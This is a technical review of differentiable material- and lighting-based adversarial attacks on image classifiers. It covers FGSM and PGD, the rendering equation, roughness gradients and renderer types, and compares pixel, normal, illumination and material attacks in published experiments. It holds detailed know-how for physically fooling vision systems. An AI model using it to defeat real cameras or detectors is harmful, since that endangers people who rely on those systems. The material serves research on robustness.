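# Differentiable material-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers

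## Classifiers, surfaces and the three places an attack can act

A differentiable material-based adversarial attack makes an image classifier give a wrong answer by altering the description of a surface (such as its colour or gloss) or the light that falls on it. The attacker chooses the alteration using gradients, which measure how much the classifier's output would change if each physical setting changed slightly. Older and better-known attacks alter the pixels of the finished image instead. The difference usually matters for security, because somebody standing in front of a camera cannot edit its pixels but can repaint an object or shine a lamp on it. This report covers only visible-light images, not those from laser scanners and thermal cameras, which respond to other properties of a surface.

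An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. The scores add up to 100%, and users take the class with the highest score as the answer. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical case. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave a rendered picture of a T-shirt a score of 86% for "T-shirt". When the researchers changed only the lighting, the top scores became 28% for "miniskirt", 21% for "T-shirt" and 6% for "boot". The attack succeeded despite the low top score, because it only needed the highest-scoring class to be wrong.

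### Adversarial examples and the gradient sign step

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong while a person still sees the right answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change people can hardly perceive could make a network misclassify an image. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images, an effect known as transfer.

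Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network already requires a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. In training, the image stays fixed and the network's weights change so as to lower the loss. FGSM turns this round. The weights stay fixed and the image changes so as to raise the loss:

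$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, with $\epsilon = 0.03$, a pixel value of 0.60 becomes 0.63 or 0.57. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

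The number $\epsilon$ is an Lp limit, a cap on the size of a change as measured by an Lp norm. FGSM uses the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any one value, so the limit is $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The cap is a proxy for human judgement, based on the assumption that if no value changes much, a person will not notice and the correct label cannot have changed.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps matter by treating a class score as a weighted total of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If each value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at $\epsilon = 0.007$ the score rises by about $1{,}054m$, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Real networks are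 not weighted totals, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, the researchers changed a network's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".

One large step is a crude way to climb. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM aims at speed and not at the smallest possible change. The standard stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick:

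$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value beyond the limit back to it. With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, three upward steps bring the pixel at 0.60 to 0.63. A fourth would bring it to 0.64, so the projection returns it to 0.63. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is a good reason to trust PGD as a test, but it comes from handwritten digits and very small photographs and doesn't prove the conjecture.

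Both methods need the gradient, and hence the model's weights. An attack made with access to the weights is called white-box. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, and either builds the attack on another model, hoping it transfers, or makes small changes to the input and observes how the output changes. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy on the small photographs against white-box PGD, and over 64% against attacks transferred from other models. Papers usually summarise such results as an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack.

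### From the lamp to the camera

Nothing so far depends on how the pixels were produced, but a material attack does. Two red mugs of the same shape, one matt and one glossy, illustrate this. Both stand on a table under a white lamp. Each mug absorbs some of the lamp's light and reflects the rest, and part of the reflected light reaches the camera.

The mugs are red because they absorb most of the green and blue light. A surface's albedo is the share of light in each colour channel that it reflects diffusely, meaning in all directions. An albedo of 0.7 for red and 0.1 for green and blue would give a strong red. The matt mug reflects light almost entirely diffusely, so a given spot on it looks about equally bright from any angle.

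The glossy mug can have the same albedo and still produce a different picture because it has a highlight. Its smooth glaze reflects some of the lamp's light much as a mirror would, before the light picks up any red, so the highlight looks white and moves when the viewer moves. The textbook chapter *Surface Reflection* describes the same effect on a lemon, which looks yellow from every side except for a whitish bright patch in certain directions.

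Roughness sets how far the highlight spreads. At low roughness the highlight is small, sharp and bright, and as roughness rises it grows wider and fainter until the glossy mug looks like the matt one. Metalness sets how metal-like the reflection is. A copper mug has almost no diffuse colour and a copper-coloured highlight, which is how people tell it from brown pottery. The surface normal is the direction pointing straight out of the surface at a given spot. It determines where the highlight sits and how squarely the light strikes, so the side of a mug that turns away from the lamp goes dark.

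The bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) describes how much of the light arriving from each direction a surface reflects in each outgoing direction. The matt mug's BRDF is flat, while the glossy mug's peaks around the mirror direction. A BRDF assumes that light leaves a surface at the point where it entered, which works well for glazed pottery but poorly for wax, leaves and skin.

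Graphics software stores all this in a few parameters. In glTF, a common file format for 3D objects, the main three are base colour, metallic and roughness. *Materials*, a tutorial from Khronos, which maintains the format, explains that each can be a single value for the whole object or a texture map, an image wrapped round the object that gives a value for every point. The choice matters to an attacker because a single roughness value for the mug gives only one number to adjust, while a roughness map of 1,024 by 1,024 points gives more than a million.

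### Where each attack enters

A renderer is a program that turns such numbers into an image. Put one in front of a classifier and the result is a chain:

**parameters → renderer → image → classifier → loss**

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, write the first four links as $Z = f[r(X); \theta]$, where $X$ is the physical scene, $r$ the renderer, $f$ the classifier and $Z$ its scores. If the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it can report how each pixel changes with each scene parameter, the attacker can follow the loss all the way back. For a parameter $m$, such as the mug's roughness, and an image $I$:

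$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I} \cdot \frac{\partial I}{\partial m}$$

The factor $\partial L / \partial I$ is the same gradient that FGSM uses, and the renderer supplies the other factor. FGSM and PGD then run as before, but they change roughness or lamp brightness instead of pixel values. Any limit the attacker sets applies to those quantities rather than to pixels.

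A pixel attack changes the image after it has been rendered. It can brighten one pixel of the mug, darken its neighbour and alter a corner of the background, and the result need not correspond to any physical change. A material attack changes the surface parameters. Lowering the roughness of the glossy mug, for example, tightens any highlight on it but leaves the table largely unchanged. A lighting attack changes the lamp, which affects the mug, table and shadow together. Material and lighting attacks cannot control pixels individually, because each parameter changes many pixels in a fixed pattern. Zeng and colleagues expected this coupling to make physical attacks harder than pixel attacks, and their experiments confirmed this.

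The line between pixels and materials is less clear than the chain suggests. Zeng and colleagues point out that any pixel attack can be read as a point-by-point change of albedo, as if somebody had painted the pattern onto the scene. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks that recolour a 3D object's texture map are effectively still pixel attacks, because they treat each point of the map as independent. Their argument seems right about the number of free choices but wrong about the physics, because a painted pattern, unlike a pattern of pixels in one image file, has to keep working when the camera position or light changes.

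### Changed materials and modelled materials

Suppose one attacker adjusts the mug's glaze until the classifier fails, and a second projects a pattern of light onto the unaltered mug. Only the first attacker changes the material, but the second still needs a model of it to predict the effect of the light, because the same pattern produces different images on matt and glossy mugs.

Papers that look alike can differ in this respect. Zeng and colleagues let their attack alter the parameters of a BRDF, among other things. Liu and colleagues keep every surface matt and alter the light or the shape instead, leaving "adversarial materials" for later work. Their T-shirt example is therefore evidence that a classifier can fail under unusual light, but it doesn't test what happens when a surface becomes shinier.

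An attack can also model gloss while changing only colour. *UniTexture* (2026), which attacks robot control policies rather than classifiers, first fits the lights and each object's ambient, diffuse and highlight coefficients to images from the robot's cameras. It then holds these fixed and optimises only the colour pattern. Without the fitting, the optimisation may exploit quirks of the renderer that no camera would reproduce.

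### Three kinds of test

How researchers test an attack matters because of that worry about quirks. In a digital test they edit an image file and pass it to the classifier. In a rendered test they change the virtual mug and have a program produce the new image. In a physical test they glaze, paint or light a real mug and photograph it.

The kind of test does not depend on the kind of attack. Researchers have printed pixel attacks on paper and photographed them, which tests physically an attack made without any surface model. Conversely, an attack on gloss may be tested only on a computer. Rendered tests also vary in strictness. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), a study of vehicle detectors, notes that differentiable renderers leave out much of the physics of light in order to provide gradients. Testing an attack in the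 renderer that produced it is therefore the most lenient check, and testing it in a second, more realistic renderer is stricter. Checking whether the modelled surface was close enough to the real one requires a photograph of the real surface.

### The shape of the field

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 28 works on attacks that use differentiable rendering: 24 attacks, three earlier surveys and one paper on metrics. Of the attacks, 18 aim to cause misclassification, 17 aim to make a detector miss or misplace an object, and many do both. The attacker manipulates texture in 15 works, geometry in 7, the object's pose in 5, illumination in 2 and the sensor in 1. The two illumination papers are by Zeng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. *RenderBender* attributes the shortage of work on illumination to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole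 scene.

These counts are better read as proportions than as an exact census. The survey dates the first attacks by differentiable rendering to 2019, yet its 24 attacks include two general papers from 2016. The 15 texture attacks don't seem to target gloss, even though Hull and colleagues define texture as colour and reflectance together. They describe camouflage for cars, patterned clothing, patches and recoloured vertices, but no changes to roughness or metalness.

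## Computing gradients through a model of reflectance

To change a mug's roughness so that a classifier fails, an attacker has to know how each pixel's value changes with roughness, which is the factor $\partial I/\partial m$ in the chain rule above. Computing this factor requires a formula that relates the surface to the pixel and a way to differentiate that formula. Nearly all renderers start from the same formula but differentiate it in different ways, and some compute exact gradients of an image much simpler than a photograph.

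### The rendering equation

Renderers that aim at realism approximate the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, lightly simplified, it reads

$$u_o(p,v)=u_e(p,v)+\int_{S^2} u_i(p,\omega)\,f_r(p,\omega,v)\,\max(n\cdot\omega,\,0)\,d\omega$$

- $p$ is a point on the surface, and $n$ is the surface normal there.
- $v$ is the direction towards the camera, and $\omega$ is a direction from which light arrives.
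- $u_o$ is the light that leaves $p$ towards the camera and so sets the pixel's brightness.
- $u_e$ is light that $p$ gives off by itself, which is zero for a mug.
- $u_i$ is the light that reaches $p$ from direction $\omega$.
- $f_r$ is the BRDF.
- $\max(n\cdot\omega,\,0)$ is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the normal, or zero for light from behind the surface. Slanting light spreads over more surface, so it counts for less.
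- The integral adds up the contributions from $S^2$, the sphere of all directions, and $d\omega$ is a tiny patch of that sphere.

The incoming light $u_i$ is hard to compute because light may reflect off the table before it reaches the mug, so $u_i$ at one point depends on the outgoing light $u_o$ at many others. A renderer can trace these reflections, which is slow, or ignore them and count only light that comes directly from a lamp.

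With one distant lamp in direction $l$ and no bounces, the integral shrinks to a product, where $E$ is the strength of the lamp:

$$u_o = f_r(l,v)\,E\,(n\cdot l)$$

For a matt surface of albedo $\rho$, the BRDF is the constant $\rho/\pi$. Dividing by $\pi$ conserves energy, because the cosine factor integrates to $\pi$ over the hemisphere above the surface, so a surface with albedo 1 reflects exactly the light that arrives. The derivative is then $\partial u_o/\partial\rho = E\,(n\cdot l)/\pi$. It is positive wherever the lamp lights the surface and does not depend on $\rho$, which makes recolouring the easiest material attack to compute.

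### What roughness does to a highlight

Gloss behaves differently. The usual model treats a glossy surface as a mass of microscopic mirrors, or microfacets, tilted in slightly different directions. A facet sends the lamp's light to the camera only if its own normal points along $h$, the direction halfway between $l$ and $v$. Belhe, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Importance Sampling BRDF Derivatives*, use the standard formula, which without the cosine factor that they fold into it reads

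$$f_{\text{spec}} = \frac{F\,G\,D}{4\,(n\cdot l)(n\cdot v)}$$

$F$, the Fresnel term, is the share of light that a facet reflects, roughly 0.04 for a glaze seen head-on and more at grazing angles. $G$ accounts for facets that their neighbours shade or hide. $D$ describes how many facets point along $h$, and roughness acts mainly through it. The most widely used choice for $D$ is the GGX distribution, with a roughness setting $a$:

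$$D=\frac{a^2}{\pi\left((n\cdot h)^2(a^2-1)+1\right)^2}$$

Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}=\frac{2a\left(1-(n\cdot h)^2(1+a^2)\right)}{\pi\left((n\cdot h)^2(a^2-1)+1\right)^3}$$

The centre of a highlight is the spot where the normal lines up with $h$, so that $n\cdot h=1$. Further out, $n\cdot h$ falls. With $a=0.3$, a fairly glossy surface, the values are:

| $n\cdot h$ | Angle between $n$ and $h$ | $D$ at $a=0.30$ | Slope in $a$ | $D$ at $a=0.31$ |
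|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 3.54 | −23.6 | 3.31 |
| 0.958 | 16.7° | 1.05 | about 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.41 | +1.23 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.16 | +0.79 | 0.17 |

Increasing the roughness therefore darkens the centre of the highlight and brightens its surroundings. Belhe and colleagues show that the sign of the change flips where the tangent of the angle equals $a$, which for $a=0.3$ is the 16.7° in the table. The cosine-weighted integral of $D$ over all directions is 1 for every $a$, so the surroundings gain as much as the centre loses, and no roughness setting makes the whole highlight brighter.

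Software often stores a roughness value other than $a$. In glTF, $a$ is the square of the stored roughness $r$, so $a=0.3$ corresponds to $r \approx 0.55$. An attacker who changes $r$ therefore needs the slope with respect to $r$, which is the slope with respect to $a$ times $2r$.

Many practical materials mix a matt part $f_d$ and a shiny part $f_s$ as $k f_d+(1-k)f_s$. As Belhe and colleagues note, the derivative with respect to the weight $k$ is $f_d-f_s$. This is positive where the matt part is stronger and negative where the shiny part is stronger, so raising $k$ can also brighten some pixels and darken others.

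### From the loss to one roughness value

If the whole mug has a single roughness $a$, its gradient is a sum over every value $I_j$ in the image:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_j}\,\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial a},\qquad \frac{\partial I_j}{\partial a}\approx\frac{E\,F\,G}{4\,(n\cdot v)}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

The second expression is approximate only because it treats $G$ as fixed, and Belhe and colleagues report that the change in $G$ has a minor effect on the derivative.

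Suppose the lamp sits right beside the camera, so that $h$, $l$ and $v$ coincide, and gives a white matt surface facing it a brightness of 1. With $F=0.04$ and $G=1$, a pixel at the centre of the highlight changes by −0.741 per unit of $a$, and a pixel on the ring where $n\cdot h=0.9$ changes by +0.043. Suppose also that the classifier's loss rises by 1 for each unit of brightness added at any of 20 central pixels and 300 ring pixels. The central pixels then contribute −14.8 to the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ and the ring pixels contribute +12.9, for a total of −1.9, so the attacker lowers the roughness but gains little. An attacker who could change pixels directly would brighten all 320 and gain from every one.

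A roughness map loosens this constraint, because the attacker can polish one spot and dull the next. It also involves many more derivatives. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a map of 1,024 by 1,024 points, a full table of them would have about 158 billion entries. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025; not the Zeng of the 2017 attack paper) point out in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* that this table is unnecessary. The attacker needs only its product with the classifier's gradient, which reverse-mode differentiation computes for all parameters in one backward pass.

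### Why edges and shadows break gradients

The formulas so far apply to a spot that the camera can see and the lamp can reach. They don't account for a parameter that changes which spots those are. Suppose a pixel straddles the outline of the mug, with the mug at brightness 0.8 covering half of it and the table at 0.2 covering the rest, so the pixel's brightness is 0.5. If the mug slides a hundredth of a pixel further into the pixel, the brightness becomes 0.506, so the true slope is 0.6 per pixel of movement. A renderer usually estimates the pixel's brightness by testing a number of points inside it, each of which lands on either the mug or the table. An infinitesimal slide moves no point from one to the other, so differentiating the renderer's arithmetic gives a slope of zero instead of 0.6.

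The edge of a shadow causes the same error, since a spot either receives the lamp's light or does not. Zeng, Cai and Zhao write the correct derivative as two terms. With $f$ for the whole product inside the rendering equation's integral:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\int f\,d\omega=\int\frac{\partial f}{\partial m}\,d\omega+\int_{\text{edges}}\Delta f\;V\,d\ell$$

Ordinary differentiation computes the first term, the interior term, correctly but misses the second, the boundary term. $\Delta f$ is the jump in light across an edge (0.6 in the example), $V$ is how fast the edge moves as $m$ changes, and $d\ell$ is a small length of edge.

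Repainting the mug, dulling its glaze or dimming the lamp moves no outline or shadow, so $V$ is zero and the boundary term vanishes. An attack that changes only materials therefore avoids a problem that much recent research on differentiable rendering has addressed. The problem returns if the attacker also bends the shape, turns the object or moves the lamp.

### How renderers get their derivatives

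Automatic differentiation is the most direct way to compute the gradients. Software records every arithmetic step of the rendering, then works backwards through the record, applying the chain rule at each step. The result is the exact derivative of the calculation the program performed, so it still lacks the missing boundary terms. *Differentiable Rendering*, a survey from 2020, notes that in scenes where light bounces between surfaces, the record takes so much memory that it limits the size of the image and the number of polygons. The survey also describes how Mitsuba 2, a research renderer, simplified the record at intervals to save space. A later method, path replay backpropagation, avoids storing light paths. As Zeng, Cai and Zhao explain, it regenerates each path from the same random seed when the backward pass reaches it.

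A neural network trained to imitate a renderer avoids both the memory problem and the edge problem, because a network is differentiable by construction. But the gradient is then the network's, and may differ from the renderer's. Liu and colleagues object that such a network is biased towards the images it was trained on, and they place the renderer of the 2017 attack paper in this class. Zeng and colleagues describe their renderer as a network layer that computes the image from a map of surface normals, a map of the light arriving from every direction, and the parameters of a BRDF with both matt and shiny parts. If that layer follows the physics directly, the objection about bias is much weaker. In either case, the layer used a fixed camera position.

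Rasterisers are the fast option. They project an object's triangles onto the pixel grid and colour each one, without tracing light through the scene. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, an attack on shapes and colours, used one called Neural Mesh Renderer. Each triangle has a single colour $t$, and its colour in the picture is $t$ times a shading value

$$s=\text{ambient light}+\sum_k \text{colour of lamp }k\times\max(l_k\cdot n,\,0)$$

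The derivative with respect to $t$ is $s$. The model leaves out highlights, shadows and light bouncing between surfaces, so it has no roughness parameter to attack. Xiao and colleagues seem to have been aware of these omissions, because they rendered their altered shapes again in Mitsuba, which models far more of the physics.

Soft rasterisation blurs outlines by replacing the hard step from mug to table with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a pixel near the edge belongs partly to each. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a renderer with a BRDF to attack object detectors. The renderer blends two surfaces by probability where one hides the other, and it reads texture maps by interpolating between neighbouring points. The gradients are smooth everywhere, but they are computed for a slightly blurred scene. The blur should matter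 little for a change of colour well inside the outline.

Path tracers are the most faithful and the slowest. They estimate the integral by following random light paths, including those that bounce several times, so they capture highlights, shadows and reflections between objects. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) lists Mitsuba 3 among the modern research renderers that can differentiate full light transport, and nvdiffrast, PyTorch3D and Kaolin as efficient rasterising alternatives. Mitsuba 3 runs on *Dr.Jit* (2022), a compiler that saves computation partly by removing derivative calculations that do not affect the requested gradient.

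Path tracers have two main ways to recover the boundary term. One is to take extra samples on the edges. Li and colleagues introduced this in 2018, but an object's outline looks different from every point that light bounces off, so the renderer must search for edges again at each bounce. Path-space methods instead pick an edge first and then build a light path through it in both directions. The other way, reparameterisation, moves the sample points with the edge so that none crosses it. Belhe and colleagues cite figures of 4 to 64 extra rays at each point for this method. Mitsuba 3 uses a variant of the edge approach called projective sampling, which takes ordinary samples and shifts them onto nearby edges. Its tutorial, *Projective sampling integrators*, adjusts the shape of a curve until its shadow matches a target, with only the shadow in view.

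Even where no edge moves, the gradient with respect to roughness is particularly hard to estimate with a path tracer. To save computation, a path tracer normally sends most of its rays where the BRDF is large. The derivative of the BRDF has a different shape and, as the table above shows, changes sign, so these rays give a noisy estimate of the gradient. Choosing rays in proportion to the size of the derivative helps, but some noise remains because positive and negative samples still have to cancel. Belhe and colleagues split the derivative into a positive and a negative part and sample each separately. For a range of common materials, this reduced the variance for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of 58.

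Speed still limits path tracers. *3DSS* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative, acknowledges that they treat visibility in a principled way but says the computation they require is a burden in long optimisations. An attack that averages over hundreds of views and lights is one such optimisation, which partly explains why rasterisers remain common in this field.

### A renderer with formulas worked out by hand

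In 2018, Liu and colleagues instead simplified the scene until they could differentiate it by hand. In their model, every surface is matt, each triangle has one colour, and only direct light from distant sources is counted. Light passes through obstacles, so objects cast no shadows.

They describe the light with spherical harmonics, a set of smooth patterns on the sphere that play the part that sine waves play for sound. Band 0 is uniform light from all sides, band 1 is light that is stronger from one side, and higher bands hold ever finer detail. Band $l$ has $2l+1$ patterns, so bands 0 to 6 have 49, and with three colour channels the light has 147 adjustable numbers. The brightness of a point with normal $n$ becomes

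$$R=\rho\sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{k=-l}^{l}A_l\,U_{l,k}\,Y_l^k(n)$$

where $Y_l^k$ is a pattern, $U_{l,k}$ its strength in the light, and $A_l$ a constant that the cosine factor determines. The derivative in $U_{l,k}$ is $\rho A_l Y_l^k(n)$, and the derivative in $\rho$ is the double sum itself. The computer has no record to keep and no network to train.

The constants $A_l$, calculated from the formulas in the appendix, are 3.14, 2.09, 0.79, 0, −0.13, 0 and 0.05 for bands 0 to 6. A matt surface averages the light so heavily that the fine bands have little effect and bands 3 and 5 have none. Of the 147 numbers, 54 therefore have a gradient of exactly zero, and the attack works mainly through the 27 numbers in bands 0 to 2. The smoothness keeps the light plausible, as Liu and colleagues intended, but it also means that the method cannot be used to test how finely patterned light would affect a shiny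 object.

These formulas let the renderer handle problems with more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an earlier renderer that used automatic differentiation, ran out of memory above 3,500. They are also easy to extend. To restrict the light to natural skies, Liu and colleagues added one more factor to the chain rule, the derivative of the coefficients $U_{l,k}$ with respect to the sun's direction and the haziness of the air.

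The paper's own comparison lists its renderer as the only one that is fast, unbiased and accurate, though "accurate" refers only to the derivatives of a matt, shadowless image. The paper also argues that a renderer can ignore changes in visibility when the change to the scene is infinitesimal. This is true for lighting and colour, because no edge moves, but not for the paper's changes of shape, where the boundary term is as large per unit of movement as in the sliding mug example. The shape gradients still include the shading of the whole visible surface, which probably explains why attacks built on them worked. However, when a search using these incomplete gradients finds no failure, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

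### Renderers without gradients

Some renderers offer no derivatives at all. *RenderBender* notes that differentiable renderers often lack simulation features such as varied scenes and driving, so researchers turn to game engines and simulators that attackers cannot differentiate. The fallback is to change a setting slightly, render again and see what happens to the loss. Zeng and colleagues did this with Blender, a free 3D program, using the central difference

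$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_d}\approx\frac{L(X+\delta e_d)-L(X-\delta e_d)}{2\delta}$$

where $X$ is the list of scene settings, $e_d$ selects the setting numbered $d$, and $\delta$ is a small step. On the highlight above, with $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives a slope of −23.63 at the centre against the true −23.58. Stepping in one direction only would give −22.45.

The method doesn't require knowing how the renderer works internally, and it accounts for changes in outlines and shadows without special treatment because each new picture includes them. Zeng and colleagues used it to shift and rotate objects, which their differentiable renderer could not do. However, it needs two renderings for every setting. Their classification scenes had 14 settings (five for light and three each for colour, position and rotation), so a full gradient took 28 renderings, though they could reduce this by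 updating a random subset of settings at each step. For a roughness map with 1,048,576 points, a full gradient would take over two million renderings, or about 24 days at one rendering per second.

A large step $\delta$ averages the slope over a wide interval, while a small one magnifies the path tracer's random noise by dividing it by a tiny number. The quality of the estimate can determine whether a search succeeds. One test in *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry* was to recover the position of a knot-shaped object from one picture. Searches that used finite differences succeeded from different starting points than those that used reparameterisation.

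### Materials that renderers still model poorly

A gradient's accuracy depends on the reflectance model, and the standard BRDF describes several everyday materials badly. Glass, for example, bends light as it passes through. According to *DiffTrans* (2026), volume rendering, which is often used to reconstruct scenes from photographs, assumes straight rays and so ignores refraction. *DiffTrans* instead uses a purpose-built ray tracer that follows each ray through the object and fits the shape, refractive index and absorption together. An attacker using an ordinary rasteriser on a glass bottle would get gradients that don't account for refraction.

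Fabric is hard to measure as well as to model physically. *SAFT* (2025), which reconstructs moving cloth from a single video, uses a fast rasteriser to follow the motion and then a slower ray tracer to estimate colour, roughness and metalness. It omits the normal map, which would carry the fine relief of the weave, because one viewpoint and an approximate shape leave that map too ambiguous. The method can distinguish a pale dye from a highlight only because the cloth's movement provides slightly different viewing angles.

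In skin, light enters at one point and leaves at another, so a pixel depends on the settings of neighbouring points as well as its own. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) handles this with a model built only for human skin, which relies on a fixed scale of skin tones and masks for the regions of the face. *HumanMaterial* (2025) notes that different combinations of material maps can produce nearly the same picture, some of them plainly wrong. Such an error may show up only under new light, not in the photographs used for fitting. This is a particular risk for attacks that keep the material fixed and model it only to predict the effect of changing a pattern or lamp.

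Existing derivatives cover layered paint only in part. Belhe and colleagues provide derivatives for the mixing weights in the general-purpose materials of film and design software, which artists usually use to build a clear coat over a coloured base. A weighted sum of layers omits the light that bounces between them, and also the metal flakes in car paint that sparkle and change brightness as the viewer moves. Measured reflectance data would capture more of this, but Belhe and colleagues exclude it because it has so many parameters that it is unclear which ones anybody would want to differentiate. An attacker has the same difficulty, since a table of measurements has no setting that corresponds to something a painter could change.

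## Changing the reflectance of a whole object, and how this compares with pixel attacks

The simplest material attack gives a whole object one new reflectance, making a mug, for example, glossier, redder or more metallic. Zeng and colleagues tried this in their 2017 paper, revised in 2019. They also attacked the same pictures through the pixels, surface normals and light, using the same networks and the same cap, so the results can be compared directly. Changing the pixels nearly always worked, while changing the material worked on fewer than one picture in five with one network and about one in thirty with the other.

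### How the experiment worked

Zeng and colleagues took objects in 51 classes from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. They rendered 125 objects per class from four fixed viewpoints and used the pictures to retrain two networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs: AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, and ResNet-34, a deeper and more accurate design. On pictures of other objects from the same classes, AlexNet was right 73.6% of the time and ResNet-34 79.4%. The researchers attacked the pictures that the networks classified correctly with the most confidence. These should be harder to attack than average, so the success rates probably understate how often each attack would work on an arbitrary picture.

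The renderer comes from *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network* (Liu, Ceylan and colleagues, 2017), which introduced it to change what an object in a photograph seems to be made of. It replaces the integral in the rendering equation with a sum over a light map of 64 by 128 directions and ignores light that bounces between surfaces. This sum has no trained weights, so the objection about bias towards training images does not seem to apply to it.

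In its original form, the renderer describes the BRDF with 108 numbers, many more than roughness and metalness need but far fewer than the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image. It describes the surface normals with two angles per pixel.

The attack was iterative FGSM. At each of up to 120 steps, the program adjusted the chosen parameters to lower the score of the correct class, rendered the scene again, and stopped if the model's answer had changed. It also clipped any colour value that differed from the original picture by more than 18 levels out of 255. A clipped picture no longer matches the scene that produced it, so Zeng and colleagues kept the steps small to make clipping rare. They tried six step sizes for each kind of parameter and used the best. Attacking all the physical parameters together took an average of 12 minutes per picture.

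To compare how visible the changes were, they used a root-mean-square measure over the $N$ pixels of the image:

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta y_i\|_2^2}$$

Here $\Delta y_i$ is the change in the three colour values of pixel $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value in the picture moves by one level out of 255, $p$ is 0.0068, and if every value moves by the full 18 levels, it is 0.122.

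### What succeeded and what failed

The final version of the paper covers 233 pictures. An earlier version covered 255 and gave somewhat different rates. The numbers in brackets in the table are the earlier version's values for the visibility $p$, in thousandths.

| What the attack changed | AlexNet, final | ResNet-34, final | AlexNet, earlier | ResNet-34, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% | 100% (7.0) | 100% (6.0) |
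| Surface normals | 89% | 88% | 89.0% (18.7) | 87.8% (11.0) |
| Illumination | 30% | 14% | 37.6% (43.9) | 18.0% (20.4) |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% | 21.6% (19.9) | 3.9% (30.3) |
| All physical parameters | 94% | 95% | 92.5% (16.7) | 92.5% (11.0) |

In the final version, the material attack fooled AlexNet on 44 pictures and ResNet-34 on 8. The pixel attack also needed much less change when it succeeded. Its visibility of 7.0 on AlexNet amounts to about one level per colour value, while the successful material attacks needed the equivalent of about three levels on AlexNet and four and a half on ResNet-34. That last figure is rough because it seems to be based on only about ten successes.

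Changing materials contributes little to the high success rate of attacking all physical parameters together. Normals alone account for most of it, and the attack on normals closely resembles a pixel attack, because each pixel has its own normal and changing it affects no other pixel. On a real surface, neighbouring normals have to fit together into one shape. Xiao and colleagues object that changing a flat map of normals from one fixed viewpoint may produce implausible shapes. If so, the 89% success rate shows what an attacker can do by choosing the shading almost freely, and a physical object might not be able to reproduce that shading.

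A second test used a network that answers questions about images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. The network picked one of 32 possible answers, so it was in effect a classifier that takes both a question and an image. Zeng and colleagues report that pixel attacks changed a correct answer in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for attacks on surface normals, 48.7% for illumination and 8.3% for material. Attacking all the physical parameters together changed a correct answer in 90.7% of cases.

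In the earlier version, the material attack did not do noticeably better on questions about whether an object was metal or rubber, though it might be expected to. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the cap, which kept the material from changing much. That version also gave 19% for the material attack overall, more than twice the final figure. The ranking of the attacks is better evidence than the exact percentages, because it is the same in both versions.

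The third test used Blender and estimated the gradients by finite differences. It succeeded against one classifier on 14 of 102 pictures and against the other on 6. In one success, the classifier labelled a cap a "helmet" after the attack had turned it by about half a degree, shifted it slightly, altered its colour by up to 0.09 in one channel and adjusted the lamp. These changes are easy to describe and would be easy to carry out. But we can learn little about the effect of colour from these successes, because the attack adjusted everything at once, and nothing about other aspects of reflectance, because it had no setting for gloss.

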